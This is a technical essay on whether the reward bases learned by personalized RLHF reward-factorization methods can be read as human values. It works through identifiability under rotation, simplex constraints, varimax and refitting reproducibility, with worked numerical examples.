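# Do learned reward bases correspond to human values?

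## What is a reward basis, and what would make it a human value?

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human choices. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a second program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. The number is higher for the kind of response people pick. Developers then use these numbers to train the chatbot, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

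An ordinary reward model scores responses the same way for everyone, while a personalized reward model adapts its scoring to each user. One common way to build a personalized model is to learn a few scoring functions that all users share and mix them in different proportions for each user. Each shared function is called a reward basis (plural bases), and the proportions are called user weights. Learning both together from many users' choices is called reward factorization.

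Reward bases might correspond to human values. If one user's reward is mostly the first basis and another's is mostly the second, the first basis could be care and the second tradition, and the weights would show how much each person cares about each value. Some proposed uses rely on something like this interpretation. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), a proposal for an "artificial democracy", begins by fitting shared bases and a set of weights for each annotator, so that each fitted mixture can act as a potential jury member. Whether such a juror represents a person's convictions or their preference for bullet points depends on what the bases are.

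### From one choice to a formula

Amina tells an assistant that her father wants her to take over the family farm, but she would rather move to the city. Response A focuses on what she owes her parents, and Response B on her right to run her own life. Amina picks A, while Ben, who asks the same question, picks B.

The usual way to turn picks into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a reward r, and the chance that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

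P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two options have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being picked. A one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Adding ten points to every reward doesn't change these probabilities. To fit the model, a computer searches for the rewards that make people's actual picks most probable. The picks don't have to be consistent, because the model gives even a surprising pick some probability.

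With a single r for everyone, disagreement cancels out. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) give the standard illustration in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. One user prefers a formal reply to a casual one, another prefers the reverse, and the pooled model gives both replies nearly equal rewards, which suits neither user.

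Rewards for individual responses are also not much use on their own, because the next response will be a new text. The reward therefore has to be a function of something every text has, namely its embedding, the vector of numbers a language model uses to represent a prompt and response. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses embeddings of 4,096 numbers from an existing reward model, which stays frozen. A reward direction is a vector in the same space, and a response scores higher the further its embedding lies along that direction.

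One could try to learn a separate direction for every user. That means 4,096 unknowns per person and usually a few dozen picks at best to pin them down. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, tried training on a single user's answers alone and needed more than 500 comparisons from that user to reach full performance. Reward factorization avoids this with an old trick from film recommendation: assume that people's tastes, however various, are mixtures of a few common ingredients. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the resulting reward of user u for response y to prompt x compactly:

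r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Here e(x, y) is the embedding. V is a table with K columns, and each column is one basis, a reward direction that all users share. The K numbers in w_u are the user weights. Multiplying the embedding by V gives the response one score per basis, and the user weights combine those K scores into one reward. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that the user prefers one to the other. Describing a new user takes K numbers instead of 4,096, and K is typically between 1 and 20.

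For example, suppose each embedding has three numbers and there are two bases. Response A has the embedding (2, 1, 0) and response B has (0, 2, 1). The first basis is the direction (1, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives A a score of 2 on the first basis and 1 on the second, while B scores 1 and 3. A user's reward for a response is the sum of its basis scores, each multiplied by that user's weight for the basis.

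| | Score on basis 1 | Score on basis 2 | Reward for Amina (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | Reward for Ben (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Response B | 1 | 3 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

For Amina, A leads by 0.7, so the model gives her a 67% chance of picking A. For Ben, A trails by 1.4, so the model, using the same two bases, gives him about a 20% chance.

The farm story has probably led most readers to name basis 1 "family duty" and basis 2 "autonomy". Every number in the table could be the same if A were a long answer and B a short one, or if A had headings and B had none. The fit uses only embeddings and picks, so naming a basis requires other information.

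### Where the bases come from

LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, learns the bases and the user weights jointly by maximizing the Bradley-Terry likelihood of all users' choices. Its distinguishing constraint is that each user's weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so it represents each user as a weighted average of the bases. For a new user, LoRe keeps the bases fixed and fits only the weights.

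Under this rule, no user can count a basis *against* a response. If some people like long answers and others like short ones, LoRe needs two bases, one for each preference. Eldagla and colleagues drop the rule in their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, and let weights take either sign, so a single basis can represent both groups. A count of a population's "values" would therefore depend partly on a modelling convention. Reward Basis Decomposition also splits each user's weights into a part that all users share and a part specific to that user. The shared part, multiplied by V, gives the population direction, and the rest gives the user deviation.

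Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each entry records which response the user picked. Singular value decomposition breaks this table into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by strength. Each pattern means roughly that certain users tend to pick alike on certain pairs. PReF keeps the strongest few patterns (six or eight in the experiments) and trains a network to reproduce them from the text of the responses. It then refines the network and the user weights together by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large user weights. PReF starts this way because the quality of the fitted model varied much more from run to run when training began from random values.

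The table only works if different users judge the same pairs, which is rare in real datasets. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore used language models to simulate most of the users, including in their experiments on a dataset of real people.

Decomposed Reward Models find their bases without reference to individual users. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took about 550,000 comparisons, subtracted the embedding of each rejected response from that of the chosen one, and ran principal component analysis on the differences. This finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on until there is one direction for each dimension of the embedding, which is 2,048 for the smaller of their models and 4,096 for a larger one. The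 method then adapts to a user through a small set of example choices, giving a direction more weight the better it predicts those choices.

This method is clever and efficient, but two of its features make it harder to interpret the directions as values. First, GPT models rather than people labeled some of the comparisons. Second, a direction can rank high because chosen and rejected texts differ a lot along it, even if people do not. The mathematical argument for treating such directions as preferences assumes that the differences average to zero, but a preference that everybody shared would make the average nonzero. Luo and colleagues describe the link between preference learning and principal components as approximate.

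This work often uses two datasets collected from real people. PRISM has feedback from about 1,500 participants in 75 countries on 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, many of them about value-laden topics. Community Alignment is larger, with about 15,000 participants, but covers only five countries. PRISM has little data on each person, with an average of 5.7 conversations per user by Lee and colleagues' count. Its participants mostly wrote their own prompts, so two people rarely judged the same pair of responses. Shenfeld and colleagues kept the PRISM participants' profiles but had a language model choose on their behalf, simulating about 50 users for each pair of responses.

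### What psychologists mean by a value

Following the psychological literature, *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) defines values as abstract principles that hold across situations and show what people find important. It contrasts them with preferences, which it describes as tied to context and often shallow. A claim about reward bases needs a more concrete notion, such as a value dimension, which is a broad, lasting priority on which people differ, as measured by an established questionnaire. Two families of these questionnaires are dominant.

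The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite, so self-direction is across from conformity and tradition. People differ mainly in how they rank these values. Nearly everyone thinks security and kindness are good, but some people would give up security first and others kindness.

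Moral Foundations Theory, from Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues, is specifically about moral judgement, so it leaves out the desire for excitement or success, which Schwartz measures. Its original five foundations are care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The revised questionnaire of 2023, the MFQ-2, has six because it splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (people get what they earn). It also calls sanctity "purity".

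In contrast to those lists, the seven attributes that Shenfeld and colleagues used to create simulated users are preferences about style: length, formality, humour, politeness, enthusiasm, confidence, and how engaging the response is. Fluency and tidy formatting also belong under style, or under general quality, where people have little to disagree about.

Values are sometimes hard to tell apart from stylistic tastes. A preference for blunt answers may be a taste in prose, or it may come from caring about honesty. Values are supposed to hold across situations, but testing for that doesn't settle the question because tastes can hold across situations too. Someone who likes short answers probably likes them whether the subject is tax law, grief or football. Evidence from outside the choices would help, such as whether people who reward bluntness also score high on a measure of values that they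 filled in separately.

People also may not want a chatbot to act out their values. Shenfeld and colleagues reproduce the profile of one PRISM participant, a young woman in Canada. Asked about her guiding principles, she mentions kindness, honesty, fairness, loyalty to friends and following the norms of the country she is in. She asks the chatbot for honest, straightforward feedback and concise answers. On sliders for how much various qualities of a chatbot matter to her, she gives fluency 100, factuality 100 and "values" 0. She is only one person, and a zero on a slider can mean several things. Still, a model that predicted her choices perfectly might contain very little of what she wrote about kindness and loyalty.

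### Four claims

"The bases correspond to human values" can mean quite different things, and the evidence for one version is often not evidence for another. In rising order of strength:

1. The basis set predicts choices. All K bases together, with the right user weights, order pairs of responses that the model has not seen in the way the users did. Guessing gets 50%. To show anything about differences between people, the mixture also has to beat one shared reward for everybody.
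2. A single basis is reproducible. Refit the model on other users from the same population, or from another starting point, and the same basis comes back.
3. A single basis can be named from what it favours. Somebody looks at the responses that score highest and lowest on it, finds what separates them, and the description holds up on new responses.
4. The user weights track an independent measure of the person's values. People with a large weight on the supposed tradition basis also score high on tradition in a questionnaire.

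A learned direction can predict preferences well without being reproducible. Eldagla and colleagues found something close to this when they split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted the population direction separately in each. On the second half's unseen pairs, the first half's direction was right 66.97% of the time and the second half's own direction 67.17%. Yet the cosine between the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.372. That is far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, but it is still far below 1. With so many dimensions, quite different directions can rank the responses that actually occur in nearly the same order. This test was on the direction all users share. Individual bases face a further difficulty, because the choice of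 axes may be arbitrary.

A reward basis can be reproducible without anyone knowing what it represents. Principal component analysis, run again on the same comparisons, returns the same directions apart from an arbitrary plus or minus sign. This is a weak form of reproducibility, and new comparisons would be a harder test. Luo and colleagues found that some of their thousands of directions do well on benchmark categories such as humour, but most have no description. They did not inspect each direction by hand to see what it stood for, and they note that they did not work with psychologists. Lee and colleagues call each basis a distinct preference style when they introduce the factorized reward, but calling it that does not verify that it is one.

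Even when dimensions of preference can be named, the names may not describe values. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses at the two ends of each of their dimensions and asked what separated them. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". This naming is about as reliable as one could hope for, since the simulated users had been built from attributes like these and the researchers could check the labels against them. But the labels describe styles, because these users' preferences differed only in style. The labels also apply to principal components computed from the scores on all the bases, not to the learned bases themselves, so no individual learned basis was named.

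A name that sounds like a value can fit the responses a basis favors without describing what users care about. Suppose the top responses on a basis tell the user to listen to their elders and keep up the family customs, the bottom ones tell them to please themselves, and a panel of readers agrees on the name "tradition". The users' weights on this basis could still be unrelated to their tradition scores on Schwartz's questionnaire. Advice about elders may come in a warmer and more formal register than advice to please yourself, and the users with large weights may have been rewarding the register.

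A match with the questionnaire would be much stronger evidence, though it could also mislead. Older people tend to score higher on tradition. If they also prefer plain paragraphs to bulleted lists, the weights on a basis that measures only formatting will correlate with tradition across the whole sample. Ruling that out would require comparing people of the same age and looking at which responses the basis scores highly.

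## Does the data determine the individual bases?

A name like "care" can describe a basis only if the fit distinguishes that basis from mixtures of it with the others. The fit usually doesn't, because people's choices depend on their total rewards, and many different basis sets add up to the same totals.

### One fit, two stories about values

The proof is short. Start from a fitted table of bases V and pick any invertible K-by-K table of numbers R, which means that a second table, R⁻¹, undoes whatever R does. Replace V by VR and each user's weights w_u by R⁻¹w_u. The reward of user u is then

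e(x, y)ᵀ (VR)(R⁻¹w_u) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

because R and R⁻¹ cancel. Every response keeps its old reward for every user. That includes responses nobody has written yet, so collecting more choices doesn't help. The columns of VR are mixtures of the old bases. With a single basis, R is just a number, and all it can do is stretch the basis or flip its sign. With two or more, R can blend them. The argument needs only that each user's reward be a weighted sum of the bases, so it also covers bases that a neural network computes from the text.

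Suppose a model has two bases, care and authority. User A has weights (2, 1) on them and user B has (1, 2). We can replace these bases with "care plus authority" and "care minus authority" without changing either user's rewards, if A's weights become (1.5, 0.5) and B's become (1.5, −0.5). For example, a response that scores 3 on care and 1 on authority scores 4 on the sum and 2 on the difference. With either pair of bases, its reward is 7 for A and 5 for B.

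| | Weights on care and authority | Weights on "care plus authority" and "care minus authority" | Reward for the example response |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | (2, 1) | (1.5, 0.5) | 7 |
| User B | (1, 2) | (1.5, −0.5) | 5 |

On the original bases, A and B hold the same two values but weight them differently. On the new bases, they share one value equally and disagree about a single trade-off. An analyst who saw that the top responses on "care minus authority" were caring might name that basis "care". B's negative weight on it would then make B look hostile to care, even though B rewards care.

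A developer who only wants good predictions can ignore this ambiguity, but it matters to anyone who interprets individual columns of V. Eldagla and colleagues point out that choosing R can give a column's cosine with a concept vector any value without changing a prediction, although the cosine can't exceed the best match within the span. They therefore report only quantities that don't depend on R, namely the population direction and each user's complete reward direction. The span doesn't depend on R either.

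### What a penalty leaves free

Most fits penalize large numbers, which makes the model less likely to memorize its training choices. Whether this penalty narrows the freedom in choosing bases depends on what it applies to. Reward Basis Decomposition penalizes the squared lengths of the population direction and the user deviations. Both are products of V with weights, so R cancels in them too, and the penalty does not reduce that freedom.

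If the penalty is instead the sum of the squares of the numbers in V and the squares of the user weights, doubling the length of a basis and halving its weights changes the penalty, so the fit settles on particular lengths. The only changes that still leave the penalty unchanged are those that preserve all lengths, namely rotations and mirror flips, which is where the phrase "arbitrary rotation" comes from.

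Both accounts of A and B remain possible under this stricter penalty. If we divide both new bases by √2 and multiply their weights by √2, A's weights become about (2.12, 0.71). The squares of these weights add up to 5, as do those of the original weights (2, 1), and the squared lengths of the two new bases have the same total as those of the original bases. The new axes are the old ones rotated by 45 degrees, apart from a flipped sign.

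Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, work out both cases for models that recommend films and other items. When the penalty applies only to the product, each learned dimension can be rescaled arbitrarily, and the cosine similarities between items depend on the scaling. In one permissible solution, every item has a similarity of zero to every other item. In their simulation of 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five known clusters, three reasonable rescalings of one fitted model gave very different similarities between items.

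The same can happen to similarities between users of a reward model. Two users with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.80. If we make the care basis ten times shorter and its weights ten times larger, the users' weights become (20, 1) and (10, 2) and their cosine similarity rises to 0.99, even though they still disagree about exactly the same responses.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is the training objective, not the cosine. If training fixes every embedding at unit length, the embeddings can no longer be rescaled. This is a reasonable reply for comparing users or items, but it doesn't help with naming bases, because a rotation changes the axes while leaving all lengths and cosines between users the same. *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings* (2019) similarly notes that any invertible transformation of word vectors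 preserves the fit, but only rotations and uniform rescaling preserve the cosines.

### Weights that sum to one

LoRe requires weights to be non-negative and sum to one. This excludes many choices of R, including the one that gave user B a weight of −0.5, but still allows many others.

Suppose there are two bases, care and tradition, and every user's weight on care lies between 0.3 and 0.7, with the rest on tradition. We could replace these bases with two mixtures, one 75% care and 25% tradition, the other 25% care and 75% tradition. A user with weight t on care would then need weight 2t − 0.5 on the first mixture to keep the same reward, so 0.3 becomes 0.1 and 0.7 becomes 0.9. Each user's new weights are still nonnegative and sum to 1, and all the predictions are unchanged, but the users now look far more polarized.

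A user with a weight of 0.1 on care would have ruled out this change, because their new weight would be −0.3. Keeping the bases from moving toward each other requires near-pure users, who put almost all their weight on one basis.

Near-pure users are still not enough to determine the bases, because the bases can also move apart. Suppose one new basis is 1.5 times care minus 0.5 times tradition, and the other is the reverse. Even a user who was 100% care now has valid weights, 0.75 and 0.25. Bose and colleagues' published objective doesn't restrict the bases, so this change is always possible. In *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022) study factorizations of the same form, with weights that sum to one and an unrestricted basis, and call them "never identifiable".

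With three bases, we can draw the problem as a triangle. The bases are its corners, each user's reward is a point, and the rule about weights requires every point to lie inside the triangle. Any larger triangle around the same points fits the data equally well. An obvious remedy is to choose the smallest triangle, or its equivalent in more dimensions, which is called the minimum-volume solution.

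The smallest triangle is guaranteed to have the true bases at its corners if there is a pure user at each corner. *Dual Simplex Volume Maximization for Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2024) explains that this condition, called separability, requires every basis to appear as a data point, and describes it as a strong assumption. The condition comes from satellite imaging, where each pixel mixes light from several materials. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), specialists there speak of "pure pixels", which might show only water, for example.

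Minimum volume also works under a weaker condition called "sufficiently scattered". For a triangle, this roughly means that the outline of the users' points encloses the circle that just touches all three sides. No user has to be at a corner, but each side must have some users on it, and those users give zero weight to one of the bases. *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2020) calls even this condition rather strong. It gives an example where the smallest triangle is the wrong one and proposes a different rule that relies on several points lying on each side.

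This condition requires some users to give care no weight, others to give tradition none, and so on for every basis. This is demanding for values, because if nearly everyone holds all of Schwartz's values to some degree, users lie in the middle of the triangle. Nobody knows where real users lie, because their positions depend on bases that the data has not yet determined.

Bose and colleagues simulated near-pure users in one experiment. Ten existing reward models served as the true bases, and in the "very diverse" setting each simulated user closely followed one of them. LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices correctly in that setting. This is impressive as prediction, but every allowed re-mixing of the learned bases would give the same accuracy, so the result can't show that they matched the original ten.

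The sum-to-one rule also allows a preference shared by all users to appear in every basis. For example, if everyone likes fluent, accurate answers, adding a "good answer" direction to every basis adds exactly one copy of it to each user's reward, because the weights total one. The bases may then be care plus quality and tradition plus quality, and the top responses on each may mainly show quality.

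Vu Thanh and colleagues suggest a restriction for film ratings that, under further conditions, determines the bases. If ratings run from 1 to 5, each basis must also stay between 1 and 5, so that it looks like the ratings of a possible person. However, a Bradley-Terry reward has no such natural range. Their guarantee also doesn't cover tables with missing entries, and in preference data nearly every entry is missing.

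### Axes picked by a statistical rule

Principal component analysis by definition fixes the axes, except for their signs, as long as no two axes capture the same amount of variation. If two axes capture nearly the same amount, a small change in the data can rotate them a long way within the plane they span.

A method can return a unique set of bases that is still wrong for naming values. In the earlier example, users A and B had weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) on care and authority. If those two bases have equal length and are at right angles, the principal components of the users' rewards, computed without subtracting the average, are "care plus authority" and "care minus authority". The method would return these components even if the true bases were care and authority, because it picks the axes that capture the most variation, and care and authority do not.

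The components that Luo and colleagues compute depend on variation among texts, not among people. The first component has the highest overall accuracy of the 100 they examined, which they take as a sign that it is the most informative direction. Perhaps it is for predicting what most annotators pick, but nothing in the procedure makes it a direction on which people disagree. Making the components orthogonal is a further assumption, since values such as care and tradition may well overlap in the texts that express them.

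Psychologists had this argument decades ago over mental tests. In the 1930s and 1940s Louis Leon Thurstone used factor analysis to look for a few abilities behind many test scores, and he wanted each factor to be a "scientifically meaningful category". His critics answered that one could rotate the factors freely without changing how well they fit the data. In 1956 the statisticians Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well when the factors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Rohe and Zeng (2020) tell this history in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* and argue that the critics were wrong about many other distributions.

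The argument rests on a theorem of James Clerk Maxwell's. Suppose each user is plotted as a point, with the weight on care on the horizontal axis and the weight on authority on the vertical axis. If the two weights are independent and both Gaussian, the points form a round cloud that looks the same at any rotation. Maxwell's theorem implies that no other distribution of independent weights has this property. If most users are near zero on both weights and a few are far out on one or the other, the cloud has streaks along the axes, so the axes can be identified from the data.

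Varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958, is a standard way of finding such streaks. It starts from principal components and rotates them to make the squared entries in each column as unequal as possible. In practice, it maximizes the sum of the entries' fourth powers. A user with weights (3, 0) contributes 81 to that sum. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes those weights to about (2.12, 2.12), which contribute only 40.5, so the sum is largest when the streaks lie along the axes.

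Rohe and Zeng prove that varimax recovers the true factors, up to their order and signs, under conditions that translate into user weights as follows:

- The users are independent draws from one population.
- A user's weight on one basis carries no information about the same user's weight on another.
- The weights on each basis are leptokurtic, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a bell curve. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian and must exceed 3 here.

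They also show that a basis meets the last condition whenever more than five-sixths of users, but not all, have a weight of exactly zero on it. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) makes the same two assumptions about independence and extreme values for a variant of the method.

Independence looks doubtful for values, because weights on opposite values in Schwartz's circle, such as self-direction and tradition, would tend to be negatively correlated. Heavy tails are possible for niche tastes, such as wanting every answer in verse. But a broad priority that nearly everyone holds to some degree could easily have a bell-shaped distribution, and then varimax would return axes that don't correspond to anything in the population.

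Being slightly non-Gaussian may not suffice either, because the streaks become faint. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives a sample size large enough for varimax to find the rotation. One term grows with the inverse square of excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3), so cutting the excess from 1 to 0.1 multiplies that term by 100. It is unclear whether the bound is tight, so a smaller sample might be enough.

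These theorems also concern tables whose entries equal the weighted mixture on average. Bradley-Terry choices pass the mixture through an S-shaped curve first, so the conditions are only a guide for preference data. When somebody needs readable axes, Eldagla and colleagues propose computing the principal axes of the user deviations and rotating them with varimax as a fallback. The result no longer depends on the arbitrary V, but it is only as good as the deviations, which did not improve prediction on real data.

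Independent component analysis relies on the same idea but doesn't require heavy tails. The factors are identifiable if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the mixing is linear. A sparsity-based approach, which is roughly what Thurstone proposed, looks for axes that give each user as few non-zero weights as possible. It finds the true bases if people's weights really are sparse. With data from only A and B, it would take A's complete reward as one basis and B's as the other, giving weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is a third interpretation of the same data, in which there are two kinds of person and no shared values.

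In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) study methods that take unlabelled images and try to learn a separate number for each underlying factor, such as an object's shape, size or position. They prove that this is impossible in principle if the factors are independent and the process that produces the images can be anything. For any set of true factors, there are infinitely many alternative sets that produce exactly the same distribution of images, but in which every new factor depends on all the old ones. This holds even if the factors are non-Gaussian, because the alternatives can bend the space of factors as well as rotate it.

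The theorem doesn't apply directly to reward bases, since users mix them linearly, but the accompanying experiment is perhaps more instructive. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, using 50 random seeds per setting. The random seed and the tuning settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-separated models without labels for the true factors. Real data may have helpful structure, so they don't rule out success, but they ask researchers to state which assumptions they rely on. For reward bases, the assumption would be about people, for example that most of them give no weight to most values. Naming the bases before fitting also removes the rotation problem, but then the method no longer discovers the values from the choices.

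### What comes back when the model is refitted

Reproducibility is easier to test on quantities that R can't change. Eldagla and colleagues tested the reproducibility of one such quantity, the population direction. They embedded each response with a frozen reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, using the 4,096 numbers it computes at the last token. They set aside 20% of conversation turns for tuning and another 20% for testing, and chose the penalties at K = 8.

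Those penalties determine how weights are split between the population part and each user's own part. The likelihood depends only on a user's total weights, so one could add any vector to the population part and subtract it from every user's own part without changing a prediction. In the tuned model, the penalty on user deviations is 1,000 times as strong as the one on the population direction, which pushes whatever users share into the population direction. This is sensible, but it makes "what the population shares" partly a product of that setting.

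All but the last row of this table come from 941 Community Alignment users with at least 100 comparisons each.

| What differed between the fits | Cosine between population directions | Correlation between their scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point, 1,500 training steps | 0.82 | – |
| Random starting point, 10,000 training steps | 0.9999 | – |
| Division into training and test data | 0.865 | – |
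| Users (two halves with nobody in common) | 0.372 | 0.924 |
| Dataset (PRISM and Community Alignment) | 0.033 | 0.610 |

The starting point stops mattering once training runs long enough. After 1,500 steps, the cosines between pairs of runs still ranged from 0.68 to 0.97, and the runs could have looked like several distinct solutions. Their average test accuracy was already 67.96%, compared with 68.14% after 10,000 steps, so stopping when accuracy levelled off would have produced a noticeably different vector from each run.

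Changing the data makes a larger difference. The fits in the third row used the same users and overlapping training sets. The halves in the fourth row shared no users, and each fit had half as much data. Both halves came from the same pool of people, so the low cosine between their directions is most likely due to chance in how the users were split, not a real difference in what the two groups value. The two directions still score responses almost identically.

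This looks paradoxical, but it follows from how the two measures work. For two directions v₁ and v₂,

cosine = v₁ᵀv₂ / √(v₁ᵀv₁ · v₂ᵀv₂)

correlation of scores = v₁ᵀΣv₂ / √(v₁ᵀΣv₁ · v₂ᵀΣv₂)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings of actual responses vary along each dimension and how the dimensions move together. The cosine treats all 4,096 dimensions alike. The correlation gives most influence to those along which responses differ a lot.

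Suppose embeddings have three uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, and let v₁ be (1, 3, 0) and v₂ be (1, 0, 3). The cosine between v₁ and v₂ is 1/10, so they are nearly perpendicular. But their scores have a correlation of 100/109, or 0.92, because the first number contributes 100 to the variance of each score and the only other number with a nonzero weight contributes 9. Both directions rank responses mostly by the first number, and their different weights on the other two seldom affect the order.

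The difference between v₁ and v₂ does show up on some pairs of responses. If two responses match on the first and third numbers and differ by 1 on the second, v₁ gives one of them a three-point lead, or a 95% chance of being picked, while v₂ gives a tie. Ordinary test data contains few such pairs, so the difference barely affects accuracy. The training data also contains few, so it provides little evidence about which direction is right.

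This could matter a great deal for values. If responses differ mostly in completeness or organization, and only slightly in deference to authority, two fits can agree on organization but contradict each other on authority. The half-sample figures are what we would expect in that case, but they would look the same if the weak dimensions contained only noise.

The comparison between datasets gives less evidence of agreement. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one direction to 1,029 PRISM users and another to a sample of 200 Community Alignment users. The cosine between the two directions is 0.033, which is hardly distinguishable from chance. Their score correlation of 0.610 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Community Alignment direction's scores correlate more strongly, at 0.749, with those of the Skywork model's own reward direction, which the researchers had not fitted to either dataset.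 The cosine between those two directions is only 0.055.

The PRISM direction also predicted only 59.8% of Community Alignment choices correctly, compared with 63.6% for the Skywork model's own direction and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment. The correlation of 0.610 between the PRISM and Community Alignment directions may therefore mean only that both reward generally good answers, and the two populations may have no values in common.

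## What does each basis favour when it is tested on labelled responses?

A basis is a list of numbers, often several thousand, so nobody can tell what it favours by reading it. Researchers instead treat it as a reward model. They multiply each response's embedding by that column of V, leaving out the other bases and the user weights, and see which responses score higher.

One way to do this uses labelled pairs. Someone collects pairs of responses to the same prompt and records which response in each pair is funnier. The researcher scores both with the basis and counts how often the funnier one wins:

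accuracy of basis k on humour = share of pairs in which v_kᵀ(e(x, y_funny) − e(x, y_plain)) > 0

Here v_k is column k of V. A basis that has nothing to do with humour should be right about half the time.

Another way is to score a large collection of responses with the basis, then ask a person or a language model how the few highest-scoring responses differ from the few lowest-scoring ones.

Testing a basis on labelled pairs and reading its highest- and lowest-scoring responses can suggest different names for it. For example, a basis might give a response one point for containing a joke and ten points for every extra hundred words. On pairs of equal length, the response with the joke always scores higher, so the basis has 100% accuracy on humour. In a mixed collection, its highest-scoring responses are the longest ones. "Length" is the better name because length determines most of its preferences.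 Labelled pairs also cover only the qualities that somebody thought to label. Reading the extremes can reveal unexpected qualities, but a reader looking for a pattern will nearly always find one.

### A hundred heads and their best scores

Luo and colleagues ran the labelled-pair test on their Decomposed Reward Models, whose bases are the principal components of about 550,000 embedding differences. They tested the 100 highest-ranked directions, which they call "heads". According to their implementation notes, these are 50 components and their negatives, because principal component analysis does not determine the sign of each component. If a component scores the funnier response higher in only 4% of pairs, its negative therefore scores that response higher in 96%.

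The researchers scored every head on two sets of labelled pairs. RewardBench covers ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. RPR (Reasonable Preference Reversal) tests preferences that depend on context, and the researchers used the five categories that had more than 80 labelled examples each. For comparison, they trained a single ordinary reward head on the same 550,000 pairs. They did this with two frozen reward models, built on Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B.

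| Category | Gemma-2B: best of 100 heads | Gemma-2B: single trained head | Llama3-8B: best of 100 heads | Llama3-8B: single trained head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.964 (head 9) | 0.690 | 0.952 (heads 7 and 37) | 0.893 |
| User-friendliness | 0.798 (heads 9 and 26) | 0.506 | 0.899 (head 10) | 0.719 |
| Storytelling | 0.825 (head 12) | 0.662 | 0.912 (head 5) | 0.838 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.885 (head 12) | 0.817 | 0.981 (head 37) | 0.875 |
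| Scientific rigour | 0.881 (head 34) | 0.881 | 0.964 (head 0) | 0.940 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 0.745 (heads 0 and 8) | 0.759 | 0.886 (head 0) | 0.868 |

With Gemma-2B, the published fractions for humour fit a category of 84 pairs, which would mean that head 9 ranked 81 of them correctly and the trained head 58. On user-friendliness, the trained head was no better than chance, while two of the components were right about 80% of the time. A single reward for everybody hides differences between responses that some directions in the same embedding separate well.

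The safety results are less encouraging because they don't single out a safety head. Luo and colleagues suggest in their introduction that one vector may correlate strongly with safety and another with humour. With Gemma-2B, the best of the 100 heads did slightly worse on safety than the trained head. Two heads tied for best, and one of them, head 0, also had the highest accuracy on ordinary chat and on each benchmark as a whole. With Llama3-8B, head 0 came first on safety, ordinary chat, reasoning and scientific rigour. A direction that does best on nearly everything is probably measuring general answer quality. Safety is arguably the category closest to a human value, since the five from RPR are mostly qualities of writing.

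### Is "the humour head" a fair name?

Humour shares a best head with different attributes in the two models. With Gemma-2B, head 9 did best on humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, while head 12 did best on both storytelling and creativity. With Llama3-8B, one of the two best heads for humour was also the best for creativity.

We need head 9's accuracy on every category to name it properly, but the researchers' table gives only the best score in each. Head 12 has the top scores on storytelling (0.825) and creativity (0.885), so head 9 can't have scored higher than those. If head 9 scored 0.8 on both, it responds to lively writing in general. With scores of 0.5, "humour" would start to look like a good name, although user-friendliness would still need explaining.

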